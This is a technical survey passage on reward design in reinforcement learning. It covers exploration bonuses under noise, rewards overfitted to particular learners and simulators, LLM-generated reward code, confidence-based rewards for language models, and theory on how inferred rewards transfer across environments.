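Estimating noise can take a lot of data, and an agent may spend that time watching the noise. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, instead reward the agent for improvement in its predictions, an idea that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, works as follows:

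1. A dynamics model predicts the next observation, and the program records the logarithm of its squared error.
2. The program updates the dynamics model at regular intervals.
3. A second network, the error model, learns how large the error was before the latest update for each kind of observation and action.
4. The bonus is the earlier error, as estimated by the error model, minus the current error.

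If an update cuts the squared error from 0.08 to 0.04, the bonus is ln 0.08 − ln 0.04, or about 0.69. For pure static, an update doesn't change the expected error, so the bonus averages about zero. It is also near zero for anything the model has finished learning.

Hou and colleagues tested this in a three-dimensional maze with 2,176 reachable states. Their agent visited 1,434 states on average when the middle room had a wall of random pixels, and 1,340 when the idle action displayed a random photograph. Both were the best results of any method, but without noise, another method that rewards distance from earlier states did best.

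The cost of this robustness is clearer in a task where the agent drives a small car in a valley. In the noisy version, the agent has an extra control that freezes the car and replaces the true observation with random numbers. The table gives the share of positions and speeds that each agent visited, averaged over five seeds:

| Bonus | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
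| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Distance from earlier states | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error with ICM's features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Prediction error was nearly the best bonus in the quiet version and the worst of these five in the noisy one. A designer who tested only the quiet version would have had no reason to reject prediction error. Learning progress lost the least performance when noise was added, but its lead over disagreement in the noisy version is small compared with the variation between seeds.

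Hou and colleagues modified Atari games so that idle actions replaced the screen with a random photograph. An agent rewarded for learning progress did best in four of six comparisons, and the noise lowered its score by less than 5% on Space Invaders and Up'n Down. The method that scored highest on ordinary Space Invaders lost its entire score when the noise was added. Both games are easy to explore by the classification that Taïga and colleagues used, so these results are better evidence about resisting distraction than about finding rare rewards. On Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, the learning-progress agent began to score within 20 million steps, while RND needed about 50 million.

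Hou and colleagues also prove that their bonus is at least proportional to the information the model gains, assuming Gaussian noise of the same size everywhere. A television that only some actions switch on breaks that assumption, so the evidence for such cases comes from the experiments.

### An informative action that bonuses ignore

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) shows that with several standard bonuses, even a perfect learner would remain distracted by noise, because it earns the most reward by ignoring useful information.

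Their agent faces a machine with an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. At the start, the agent chooses between two permanent modes. In inspection mode, the machine immediately shows whether the alarm will ever ring, and then its display goes blank. In play mode, the display stays on and responds to each button press with a digit that the agent controls and a colour chosen at random. The agent can observe the alarm in both modes and already knows the rule the display follows.

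Inspection gives the agent strictly more information than play. After inspecting, the agent knows the rule, so it could generate realistic display outputs for itself, and it still observes the alarm just as it would in play mode. An agent that chose to play cannot make up for the missing answer in the same way, because however long it waits, there is a world where the alarm rings later that has so far looked exactly like the world with no alarm. The agent can only guess between them.

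One standard bonus pays for surprise, measured as −log₂ of the probability that the agent gave to what it then saw. A fair coin toss is worth 1 bit. Viteri and colleagues assume that the agent gives a probability of one half to the alarm never ringing, with each successive delay half as likely as the one before. From their definitions, the average surprise in the first 21 steps (the start, ten display readings and ten alarm readings) is roughly:

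| Source of surprise | Inspect | Play |
|---|---|---|
| First observation | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Ten display readings | 0 bits | 10 bits |
| Ten alarm readings | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Total | 3 bits | 14 bits |

The display gives the playing agent another bit every time, although it learns nothing from the random colours. Viteri and colleagues prove that every policy that maximizes this bonus skips inspection, for any discount factor between 0 and 1.

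A count-based bonus leads to the same choice. After inspection, nearly every observation is the same blank or silent reading. If the nth occurrence of a reading earns 1/√n, a hundred identical readings earn about 19 in total. In play mode, the agent can replace half of them with two display outputs that appear about 25 times each, and earn about 30. The proof covers every scoring period of at least 64 steps. Empowerment, which rewards an agent for its influence over what it will observe, also favours play, because the agent controls the digits on the display.

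These faults are in the objective, because the proofs compare the best possible policies for each bonus and involve no training. A better learner would only skip inspection more reliably, so the designer has to change the reward. With Metoyer's reset button, a better algorithm might have been enough, because solving the task still earned the most reward.

The proofs cover each bonus without a task reward. If knowing about the alarm helped with the task, the task reward could make inspection worthwhile, provided β was small enough. But the designer would again have to choose this weight before knowing which information will matter.

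### When rewards for learning do work

On the alarm machine, an agent does choose to inspect if its reward is information gain, the reduction in its uncertainty about which world it is in. Inspecting gives it 1 bit immediately, and observing the alarm later gives it 1 more on average. An agent that plays instead also gains 2 bits on average, but has to wait for all of them. Inspecting therefore earns more reward with any discounting or over any finite scoring period. With no discounting and no time limit, the two policies tie at 2 bits, so even this reward doesn't guarantee that the agent inspects.

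Viteri and colleagues prove a general result for a simpler setting, with finitely many possible worlds, actions and observations, and an agent that gives every world a probability above zero. In this setting, a policy that gathers strictly more information always has a higher total information gain, as long as there is no discounting. The same is true of the Brier reward, the sum of squared changes in the agent's probabilities. The result doesn't cover the alarm machine, because the delay could be any number, which makes infinitely many possible worlds. Viteri and colleagues extend the result for information gain to some infinite sets of worlds, under stricter conditions.

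Other ways of rewarding a change in beliefs can fail even with finitely many worlds. In another example, 16 equally likely worlds differ in four hidden bits. The agent can learn all four at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. The totals follow from the definitions:

| Reward for a change in beliefs | All four bits at once | Three bits, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
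| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Brier | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Sum of absolute changes | 1.88 | 3 |
| Hellinger (squared changes in square roots) | 1.50 | 1.76 |

Under either of the last two rewards, several small changes add up to more than one large one, so the agent earns more by learning less. Both rewards favour inspection on the alarm machine, so a designer who tested them only there would have missed the fault.

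Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that ranks policies correctly for any set of worlds, but no general algorithm can compute it. They tested simplified versions in 22 small problems with four or eight worlds each. One version left the agent better informed than the Brier reward did in 18 problems, worse informed in two, and equally informed in two. An earlier benchmark, whose success criterion they had set in advance, produced no wins over the Brier reward, so any practical advantage is uncertain.

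The guarantees also require the agent to start with a list of possible worlds that includes the real one. An agent that plays Atari games from the screen has no such list. Writing one means deciding in advance how environments can differ. If a new environment has a kind of noise or a hidden switch that the list leaves out, the guarantees no longer apply.

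## Rewards tuned to one learning algorithm or one simulator

A reward that works with one learner can fail with another on the same task. The exploration bonus RND helped PPO far more than Rainbow on Atari games, but those experiments also differed in other ways. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) isolated the learner's effect by testing thousands of rewards in one small environment and changing one setting at a time. How well a reward did under one setting barely predicted how well it did under another. Changing the physics can be just as damaging, as engineers found when they moved robots from a simulator to a real floor.

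### Thousands of rewards for one hungry agent

The test world is a version of the grid in which Singh, Lewis and Barto tuned a thirst penalty. Food is in one corner and water in another, and the agent cannot eat while thirsty. It is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten. After it drinks, thirst returns with probability 0.1 per step. Each episode lasts 200 steps, and the designer's objective is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry.

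Each reward has four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Booth and colleagues gave each number one of nine values from −1 to 1. After removing combinations that obviously encouraged the agent to stay at the water, they had 5,196 rewards. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each reward for 2,000 episodes and counted the fed steps throughout training, out of a possible 400,000. They repeated the experiment with other discount factors and another learning rate, which sets how far each experience moves the agent's estimates. The discount factor is formally part of the task, but designers usually pick one that suits the algorithm.

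Two of the rewards changed places almost perfectly. The scores are averages over 1,000 further runs, calculated from the intervals that Booth and colleagues report:

| | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 | −0.5 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Fed, thirsty | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 0.5 | −0.05 |
| Fed steps with γ = 0.99 | about 99,000 | about 8,600 |
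| Fed steps with γ = 0.5 | about 9,900 | about 96,300 |

Some arithmetic suggests why reward A fails when γ is 0.5. Consider a thirsty agent standing at the water. If it never drinks, it loses 0.05 per step, which adds up to 0.1 after discounting. If it drinks, it loses 0.1 per step until it reaches the food, n steps away, and then earns 0.5 per step, worth about 1 in total. Drinking is therefore worth roughly

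−0.2 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ) + 0.5ⁿ

which is better than −0.1 only if n is 3 or less. Food and water are 3 to 9 steps apart on the smaller of the two grids in the paper and at least 5 apart on the larger one. In most layouts, then, the agent does best by never drinking, so it never eats. With γ at 0.99, future meals easily outweigh the walk.

Reward B still favours eating when γ is 0.99, so it probably fails there because of a problem with learning. The penalties for staying hungry can add up to 50 instead of 1, and Q-learning may need many more updates to estimate such large totals.

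These two are among the most extreme of the 5,196 rewards. To compare all of them, Booth and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which measures how often a pair of rewards ranks in the same order under two settings. It is 1 if the order always matches and 0 if it matches half the time. Changing the discount factor gave values between 0.04 and 0.12, and changing the learning rate gave 0.11. At 0.12, the order matches for about 56% of pairs.

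Some of this disagreement is noise, since each score averages only ten runs. But when Booth and colleagues retrained with each of the leading rewards 1,000 times, the best reward for one setting did significantly better in that setting than a reward from another setting's top three in 16 of 18 comparisons. The best reward for one learner is therefore usually not the best for another, though it won't necessarily do as badly as A or B.

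Changing the whole algorithm also usually changed which reward worked best. Booth and colleagues tested 107 expert-written rewards with four learning algorithms: Q-learning, PPO, A2C and DDQN. The best reward differed between every pair of algorithms except PPO and A2C, which both did best with the designer objective itself. One reward kept DDQN agents fed for 232,055 of a million steps but A2C agents for only 107. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. A smaller gap was expected because the reward had been picked for its large difference.

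A reward tuned with one learning algorithm can still work with another. For example, the reward network that Zheng and colleagues trained also helped a Q-learning agent. But Booth and colleagues' rewards became tuned to a particular learner even though they depend only on hunger and thirst, which left little room for such tuning.

### What experts do by trial and error

Booth and colleagues found that 22 of the 24 practitioners who answered their survey had refined their latest reward by trial and error. To study this process, they watched 30 researchers and students with experience of reinforcement learning. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the hungry agent, with a $10 bonus for the ten best results. Participants tried about four different rewards on average.

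Booth and colleagues then tested these rewards with standard versions of PPO, A2C and DDQN. Twenty-two participants had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in easy layouts. Fifteen of them had overfitted, meaning that a reward they had rejected clearly beat their final choice with at least one algorithm. One participant rejected a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031. However, the threshold for "clearly" was only 20,000, or four extra fed steps per episode. Each final choice was compared with several rejected rewards under three algorithms, so noise could have produced some of these gaps, and 15 may be too high.

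A second problem did not depend on the learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues calculated the best plan under each submitted reward and checked whether it kept the agent as well fed as possible. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed this check when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed in every layout. One participant's reward gave the agent 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty and 1.0 for being neither. The best plan under this reward was to go and eat when food was nearby, but to stay at the water and collect 0.5 at every step when food was in the opposite corner.

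Most participants had ranked the four conditions by how good each seemed, and they saw being hungry but not thirsty as partial success. Few considered that an agent can collect a reward for partial success repeatedly. An expert who tested only the easier layouts would not have noticed the mistake.

### Reward code written by language models

*Eureka* (2023) hands the trial and error to a large language model:

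1. The model reads a description of the task and the simulator's code, and writes several reward functions as short programs.
2. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a new policy with each program.
3. A fixed measure of success, such as running speed, scores the policies.
4. The best program goes back to the model with its score and a record of how each part of the reward changed during training.
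5. The model writes improved versions, and the loop repeats for a set number of rounds.

*RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a typical reward program for a simulated four-legged robot. The program adds rewards for forward speed, facing forward and staying upright, then subtracts a penalty for moving sideways or vertically. People can read such a program and spot some faults before using it. But the learning algorithm and the simulator stay fixed during the search, so the search can tune a reward to either one, as a human designer can.

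### From the simulator to a real robot

A simulated robot can often score higher by straining its motors or moving unnaturally, so a search that considers only the score tends to favour rewards that don't penalise such behaviour. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tested a policy trained on Eureka's reward on a real Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot that had to walk along a five-metre track at 2 metres per second. The robot did not walk at all.

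Ma and colleagues made two changes. First, they told the language model to include safety terms in the reward, such as ones for smooth and stable movement. Second, they added domain randomization, which trains a policy under many physical conditions so that it cannot rely on one exact value for friction, gravity or motor strength.

To choose those conditions, Ma and colleagues took a policy trained with the safer reward and varied one physical property at a time, recording the range over which the policy still worked. The language model then generated 16 sets of ranges within those limits, each specifying which properties to vary and by how much. Ma and colleagues tested a policy from each set on the real robot.

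| Reward | Physics during training | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Fixed | 0 | 0 |
| DrEureka | Fixed | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka | Varied within the tested limits | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| DrEureka | Varied without the tested limits | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Designed by people | Varied by people | 1.32 | 4.17 |

The first two rows differ only in the reward, so most of the improvement came from the reward. However, the two rewards came from separate searches and may differ in more than their safety terms. The training conditions also had a large effect. In the fourth row, with the same reward but badly chosen ranges, 15 of 16 policies moved so dangerously that Ma and colleagues counted their speed as zero.

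The method also worked for balancing on a soft yoga ball, a task that the simulator could not model properly. With a loose tether for support, the real robot stayed on for 15 seconds on average. In a third task, a robot hand turned a cube further with DrEureka's policies than with the human-designed one (an average of 4.67 radians versus 3.24), but it dropped the cube sooner.

None of these robots learned in the real world, so the experiments test whether a policy transfers, not whether a new agent could learn from the reward there. An agent that kept learning on the real robot might have overcome the problems caused by Eureka's reward, though it might have damaged the motors first.

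### Lucky runs and unfamiliar tasks

The loop gives uneven results even in the simulator. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) ran Eureka ten times on each of five tasks with a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano. They trained agents with each final reward on four new random seeds and compared these agents with ones trained on the simulator's default reward.

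| Task and measure | Default reward | Eureka, average of ten searches | Eureka, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed | 7.04 | 5.55 | 7.82 |
| Humanoid, speed | 5.79 | 3.99 | 5.90 |
| Cabinet, share of steps with drawer open | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Quadcopter, distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Pole balancing, squared error (lower is better) | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0045 |

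The average search produced a reward worse than the default on every task, but the best of ten searches beat the default on four. Cardenoso and Caarls picked the best search using these same scores, so the last column probably overstates its performance slightly.

Eureka writes better rewards when it uses a stronger language model. Gao and colleagues tested it on seven tasks, using a scale on which training with the task score alone gets 0 and a human expert's reward gets 1. Eureka averaged 0.63 with GPT-4o mini and 2.00 with GPT-4o. Nearly half of the second figure comes from the cabinet task, where the human reward did badly, and Eureka still trailed the human rewards on the ant and the humanoid. Its rewards beat the task score alone on six of the seven tasks with the weaker model and on all seven with the stronger one, so even a mediocre written reward seldom did harm, at least in the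 simulator it was written for.

Cardenoso and Caarls also built their own system, LEARN-Opt, in which the language model devises the measures of success too. They used a single random seed for all training during the search. On new seeds, the ant's average speed fell from 6.27 to 5.30, and the share of steps with the drawer open fell from 0.36 to 0.15. They suggest that the rewards had overfitted to the seed. Their Eureka searches used the same fixed seed but often did better on new ones, so the evidence for overfitting is weak. Such overfitting would matter only to a designer who wants to reuse the reward, because anyone who needs just one good policy can keep the one already trained.

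*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra, 2026) uses five new tasks because a language model may have seen the published rewards for standard ones. The paper compares a search over rewards alone with a search that could also rewrite what the agent observes. In a grid world where the agent had to put one object next to another, the reward-only search led to 19% success and the joint search to 99%. In a longer task across several rooms, they led to 1% and 85%. But when a simulated robot arm had to follow a moving point, the reward-only search did better, with 70% against 45%. The paper's analysis gives different figures for the reward-only searches (2%, 4% and 71%), but the pattern is the same. In the grid worlds, the raw observations made it hard to learn how objects related to each other, and no reward in the search made up for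 that.

The joint search was also unreliable. In five attempts at the task with several rooms, two reached 76% and 69%, and the other three stayed below 10%.

Jaswal and colleagues also retrained agents under changed conditions with the rewards and observations they had found for two robot tasks:

| Task | Change | Original success | Success after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, staying in place when pushed | Pushes twice as strong | 50.3% | 17.8% |
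| Same | More frequent pushes | 50.3% | 10.3% |
| Arm following a point | Faster point | 53.9% | 45.1% |
| Same | Larger path | 53.9% | 29.9% |

The new conditions are harder for any agent. Jaswal and colleagues did not search for a new reward under these conditions or train agents there on the plain objective, so the drops don't show how much better a new reward would have done, or whether the old reward did worse than the plain objective.

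### A language model's confidence as its reward

Language models can also learn to reason through reinforcement learning. Usually, the model writes several answers to a maths problem, a program compares each with the known solution, and training makes the correct answers more likely. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) describes Intuitor, which instead rewards the model's own confidence and so needs no known solutions. Researchers designed this reward rather than finding it by search, but its value also depends on the learner.

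A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Intuitor's reward, called self-certainty, measures how far these probabilities are from being all equal:

self-certainty = average over the answer's tokens of KL(U ‖ π)

Here π is the model's probability distribution over tokens, U gives every token the same probability, and KL measures how much two distributions differ. With two possible tokens, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a score of 0, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.51, and 0.99 and 0.01 give 1.61. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so the reward is useful only if confident answers tend to be better.

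Researchers have since tried other internal signals. *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (2026) uses the size of a gradient as the reward, and *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) proposes using internal feedback selectively.

*No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested self-certainty and two similar measures on several small Qwen models. Base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, generally improved for about 20 updates of 128 problems each, or about a third of the 7,500 training problems. Their scores then declined, eventually to below where they had started, and in some runs training collapsed. Models already trained to follow instructions gained little or got worse.

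The results for one base model, Qwen2.5-3B, on a set of 500 problems suggest what the reward was doing:

| Updates | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 261 |

(The paper gives the last total as 235, but its breakdown adds to 261 correct answers and 235 wrong ones.) The early gain came almost entirely from better formatting. At first, the model's responses often rambled and didn't put the answer where the test required. Rewarding confidence made the responses shorter and more direct, but further training made the model settle too quickly on wrong answers. Words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a change in reasoning, became rarer. In Qwen3-1.7B, their frequency fell from 0.054 to 0.034 over 80 updates.

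Training removed the weakness that the reward corrected, so after 20 updates the reward no longer suited the model.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether initial uncertainty mattered by averaging the weights of a base model and its instruction-trained version in different proportions. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is higher when a model spreads probability over more tokens. Mixtures that started with an entropy of 0.489 or more improved substantially, while those at 0.436 or less barely improved. The mixtures also differed in how much of the instruction-trained model they included, so entropy may not have caused the difference in improvement.

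Unlike the other base models, Qwen2.5-Math, which had extensive training in mathematics, kept improving throughout. Zhang and colleagues think it had enough knowledge to reason well with less hesitation. Stopping after 20 updates would have protected the other models but prevented some of Qwen2.5-Math's gains.

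## What success in one set of environments can guarantee about another

Each failure described so far came from a particular search, and a better search might have avoided some of them. But even unlimited data from one set of environments can leave open what a reward will do in another. Suppose an action leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability. If each outcome earns a reward of 1, the action is worth 1 on average. It is also worth 1 if the first outcome earns 2 and the second earns nothing. An agent that maximizes average reward will behave identically in both cases, so nobody can tell from its behaviour which reward it has. The difference appears when the second outcome's probability rises to 0.9:

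| Rewards for the two outcomes | Average value at first | Average value after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 8.5 and −6.5 | 1 | −5 |

If a safe alternative pays 0.5, all three rewards favour the risky action at first. After the change, only the first one does.

### A theorem about inferred rewards

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved a general version of this. Their subject is reward learning, in which a program infers an unknown reward from data, such as an expert's behaviour. Let τ₁ be the dynamics that produced the data and τ₂ the dynamics in which someone will use the inferred reward. Take any true reward R₁, and choose any number L(s, a) for each action a in each state s. The theorem says that there is always another reward, R₂, with two properties:

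- Under τ₁, every action has the same average immediate reward as it has with R₁.
- Under τ₂, every action whose outcome probabilities have changed has an average immediate reward of L(s, a).

The proof solves two equations for each such action, one for the old average and one for the new. A solution always exists because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

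The theorem requires that the reward can depend on an action's outcome, not only on the state and the action, and that the data depend on the reward only through the long-run value of each action. The second condition holds for behaviour from a perfect expert and for two standard models of an imperfect one. When both conditions hold, the data do not constrain the inferred reward wherever the dynamics have changed. This is a worst case, because the theorem shows that a misleading R₂ fits the data, but not that a learning program would select it.

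Some kinds of data avoid the problem. Skalse and colleagues also considered data from people comparing short pieces of behaviour, including single steps. If people make more mistakes when two pieces are close in value, and in exactly the way the program assumes, then unlimited comparisons determine the reward for every outcome that can occur. In the example above, people would compare the two outcomes directly, and their answers would distinguish rewards of 1 and 1 from rewards of 2 and 0. Only the rewards for outcomes that were impossible in the original environment would remain unknown.

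### Changes of start state, discount and dynamics

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked when a reward inferred from an expert's behaviour is guaranteed to favour the right actions after the environment changes. A new starting state is harmless if the expert could have reached every state, because the inferred reward then favours the right actions from all of them. If the discount factor or the dynamics change, they found no guarantee that the best policy under the inferred reward is the right one. They supposed that small changes would do little damage.

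After any change in the dynamics, however small, a reward that fits the old data perfectly can be as far as possible from the true one. Skalse and Abate (2024) show this in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using a distance between rewards that ranges from 0 to 1 and limits how much an agent can lose by maximizing one reward instead of the other.

A slippery grid illustrates this. An agent that tries to go right ends up to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third, and the other directions work the same way. One reward function gives 1 for any move that ends further right and −1 for any that ends further left. A second gives −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for either diagonal on that side, with the signs reversed on the left. Trying to go right earns 1 on average under both,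 since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. If the ground stops being slippery, the agent goes right under the first reward function and left under the second.

If the agent had slipped only 1% of the time, the second reward would have to give 199 for each diagonal to have the same effect. Small changes in dynamics therefore reverse an agent's behaviour only if some rewards are extreme, and limiting the size of rewards would exclude the worst cases. Skalse and Abate (2023) note that restricting the possible rewards can remove such counterexamples. Such a restriction is safe only if the true reward also obeys it.

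Shaping rewards leave the best policy unchanged under any dynamics, but only for the discount factor in their formula. Suppose an agent can go straight to an exit or stop at a halfway point first. A shaping reward with a potential of 100 at the halfway point and a discount factor of 0.99 adds 99 to the reward for reaching that point and subtracts 100 from the reward for leaving it. If the agent also uses a discount factor of 0.99, these changes cancel, because 99 − 0.99 × 100 = 0. If it uses 0.95, the detour gains 99 − 95 = 4, which may be enough to make it the better route.

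### Learning from several environments

Data from a second environment can determine rewards that data from the first could not. In the two-outcome example, behaviour at equal probabilities shows at best that the rewards add up to 2. Behaviour after the change could show that 0.1 times the first reward plus 0.9 times the second is 1, in which case both rewards must be 1. With three outcomes, two environments would not be enough to determine all the rewards.

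Less needs to be found out if the reward depends only on the state and the action. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives conditions under which two experts with the same reward but sufficiently different dynamics provide enough information for any new dynamics. Under other conditions, one expert is enough for small changes in the dynamics. These results don't contradict the theorem, which requires rewards that depend on outcomes.

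In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the program choose the environments in which the expert gives demonstrations. They proved that the loss in a new environment has at most two parts. One shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other comes from aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but don't affect behaviour in any of the available ones, so more demonstrations in the available environments cannot reduce it.

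They tested the method in random worlds with 20 states. Each program could use up to ten different dynamics and saw 100 demonstrations. The table gives the worst loss over 1,000 unseen dynamics, multiplied by 100:

| Method | Training dynamics all about equally different | Training dynamics unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Infer a reward, choosing the most informative dynamics | 2.86 | 12.63 |
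| Infer a reward, taking the dynamics in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Infer a reward from one set of dynamics | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copy the expert's behaviour from one set of dynamics | 15.05 | 20.01 |

With only one set of dynamics, inferring a reward worked less well than copying the expert, so rewards do not always transfer better than policies. An environment's usefulness for inferring the reward also depended little on whether the expert could succeed there. In a second experiment, the program often chose mazes whose goals were all walled off. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that no ordinary square had a higher reward than another.

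### When a designer selects a reward for its results

In all this work, the program isn't given the true reward. A designer who tunes an intrinsic reward does know the objective and keeps the candidate that scores highest on it, so the theorem doesn't apply directly, but the ties it relies on still occur. Two candidates that lead to the same behaviour in the selection environments get the same score there, even if they would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. For an agent that plans perfectly with correct probabilities, rewards of 1 and 1 tie exactly with rewards of 2 and 0.

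Selecting rewards by their results can leave even more of them tied than inferring them from an expert's behaviour. An imperfect expert makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, so we can infer from its behaviour how bad each mistake is. We can't infer this from a perfect planner's score, and Skalse and colleagues show that rewards can share all their optimal actions while differing widely in other ways. Different behaviours can also achieve the same score.

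Some of these ties disappear when the agent has to learn. A reward that is sometimes 2 and sometimes 0 is noisier than a steady 1, so the agent may take longer to learn from it and score lower. Shaping rewards also affect how fast an agent learns. But a search that selects the steady reward does so because that reward helps in the old environments, and it could select a noisier reward for the same reason if the noise helped exploration there.

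The set of candidate rewards also matters. A large reward network might be able to represent the theorem's R₂, which can assign a separate reward to every outcome of every action. The worm-eating bird's reward had only two weights, so the search could not find most such rewards. This limit prevents arbitrary behaviour in new environments but doesn't ensure good behaviour, as the bird's reward would still draw it away from food that stayed in one place.

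Selection by results provides one guarantee that inference lacks. Suppose scores range from 0 to 1, and the new distribution Q draws from the old one, P, 90% of the time and from unfamiliar environments the other 10%. The tuned reward then keeps at least 90% of its old average score. Its transfer loss is at most 0.1, since no other reward does better on the familiar part and the unfamiliar part can add at most 0.1 to the loss. More varied selection environments help by making less of Q unfamiliar. A designer who instead maximizes the worst score across the selection environments is guaranteed at least that score on any mixture of them. Neither method guarantees anything in an entirely new environment.

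A similar bound covers tiny changes in dynamics, if the agent learns only from experience. An agent in the box world lives for 20,000 steps. If a change alters the result of each step with a probability of at most 1 in 200,000, at least 90% of lifetimes contain no altered step, and in those lifetimes the agent behaves exactly as it would have before. The average score can therefore fall by at most 0.1, however large the reward values are. This is consistent with the results of Skalse and Abate, who compare the best policies for the new dynamics, because an agent with a short life may never find those policies. The bound is useless for much larger changes, because if one step in 1,000 changes, nearly every lifetime contains an altered step.

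### Accurate rewards that train bad policies

Programs that learn rewards often fit a neural network to examples, and a natural way to check the network is to measure its average error on new examples. A low error doesn't ensure low regret, which is the true reward an agent loses by following its policy instead of the best one. Fluri and colleagues study this mismatch in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*.

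A reward model can be exactly right on 999 of 1,000 test examples and still mislead an agent trained on it. Suppose that in the last example the agent is in a rare state worth 0, and the model predicts 10. The average error is only 0.01. But if no other state is worth more than 1, an agent trained on the model will go to the rare state and stay there if it can, earning nothing. The test examples contained few visits to that state because the agent that produced them had no reason to go there, so the average error gives little weight to a state where the new agent may spend most of its time.

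Large errors can also leave the best policy unchanged, as when every reward is multiplied by 100. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, found a less obvious case. They trained a reward model on a grid world where the goal was in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The true reward was 1 when the agent reached the goal and 0 otherwise. An agent standing on the goal hides it, so the model could fit the examples with a simpler rule that gave 0 if a goal was visible and 1 if none was.

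Michaud and colleagues used artificial test images to confirm that the model had learned something like this. When they deleted the goal, the model predicted a reward close to 1 even though the agent had reached nothing. They then created a world with goals in both corners. When the agent reached one, the other was still visible, so the model predicted about 0 instead of 1. Everywhere else it predicted slightly negative values.

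Although the feature had failed, agents trained on these wrong reward values did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal still earned more than anything else. Michaud and colleagues point out that the reward would fail badly if the world contained an object that removed all the goals, since the agent would go to that object instead, but they did not build such a world to test this.

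Results on the Atari game Seaquest were similar. The reward model relied mainly on the score shown on the screen, and its predictions became much noisier when Michaud and colleagues removed the score. Without the score, agents trained on the reward model scored 540, compared with 934 for agents trained on the true reward. With it, they scored 712 and 1,746, so removing the score did not widen the relative gap.

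Selecting rewards by results avoids part of this problem, because the search trains agents on each candidate reward and measures what they achieve. A candidate that led agents into a worthless state would get a low score if they found that state during the search. But this test would also miss any state or object that exists only in later environments.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

An agent could allow for these gaps by not taking its reward literally in unfamiliar conditions. This is the idea behind inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017. They assume that a designer is likely to write a particular reward to the extent that it leads to good behaviour in the environment the designer had in mind:

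probability of the written reward ∝ exp(β × true reward earned there by an agent following it)

Here β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The agent uses this formula to work out how well each of many possible true rewards explains the written reward, then updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule. If two possible rewards would have led to the same behaviour in the original environment, the agent treats them as equally likely unless it already had a reason to prefer one.

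In the main experiment, the designer pictures a robot crossing dirt and grass to reach a target. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map is 5% lava, which the designer never considered. Any reward or penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on the training map, so the robot cannot infer anything about the value of lava from the written reward.

A robot that knows it is uncertain about the reward for crossing lava can still choose to cross it. Suppose the robot thinks that crossing a lava square is equally likely to be worth −1, 0 or 1, and that the short cut across it saves 0.4 in travel penalties. The average value of lava is 0, so a robot that maximizes its average reward takes the short cut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot plan for the worst of its candidate rewards. The short cut would then be worth −0.6 compared with the longer route,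 and the robot would go round.

This cautious robot entered lava in substantially fewer runs than one that followed the written reward literally. It also did better in a test with two sensors that had always agreed on the training map. On the test map, one sensor classified some squares as the target and the other classified them as grass. The literal robot could head for those squares, while the cautious one went to a target that both sensors detected.

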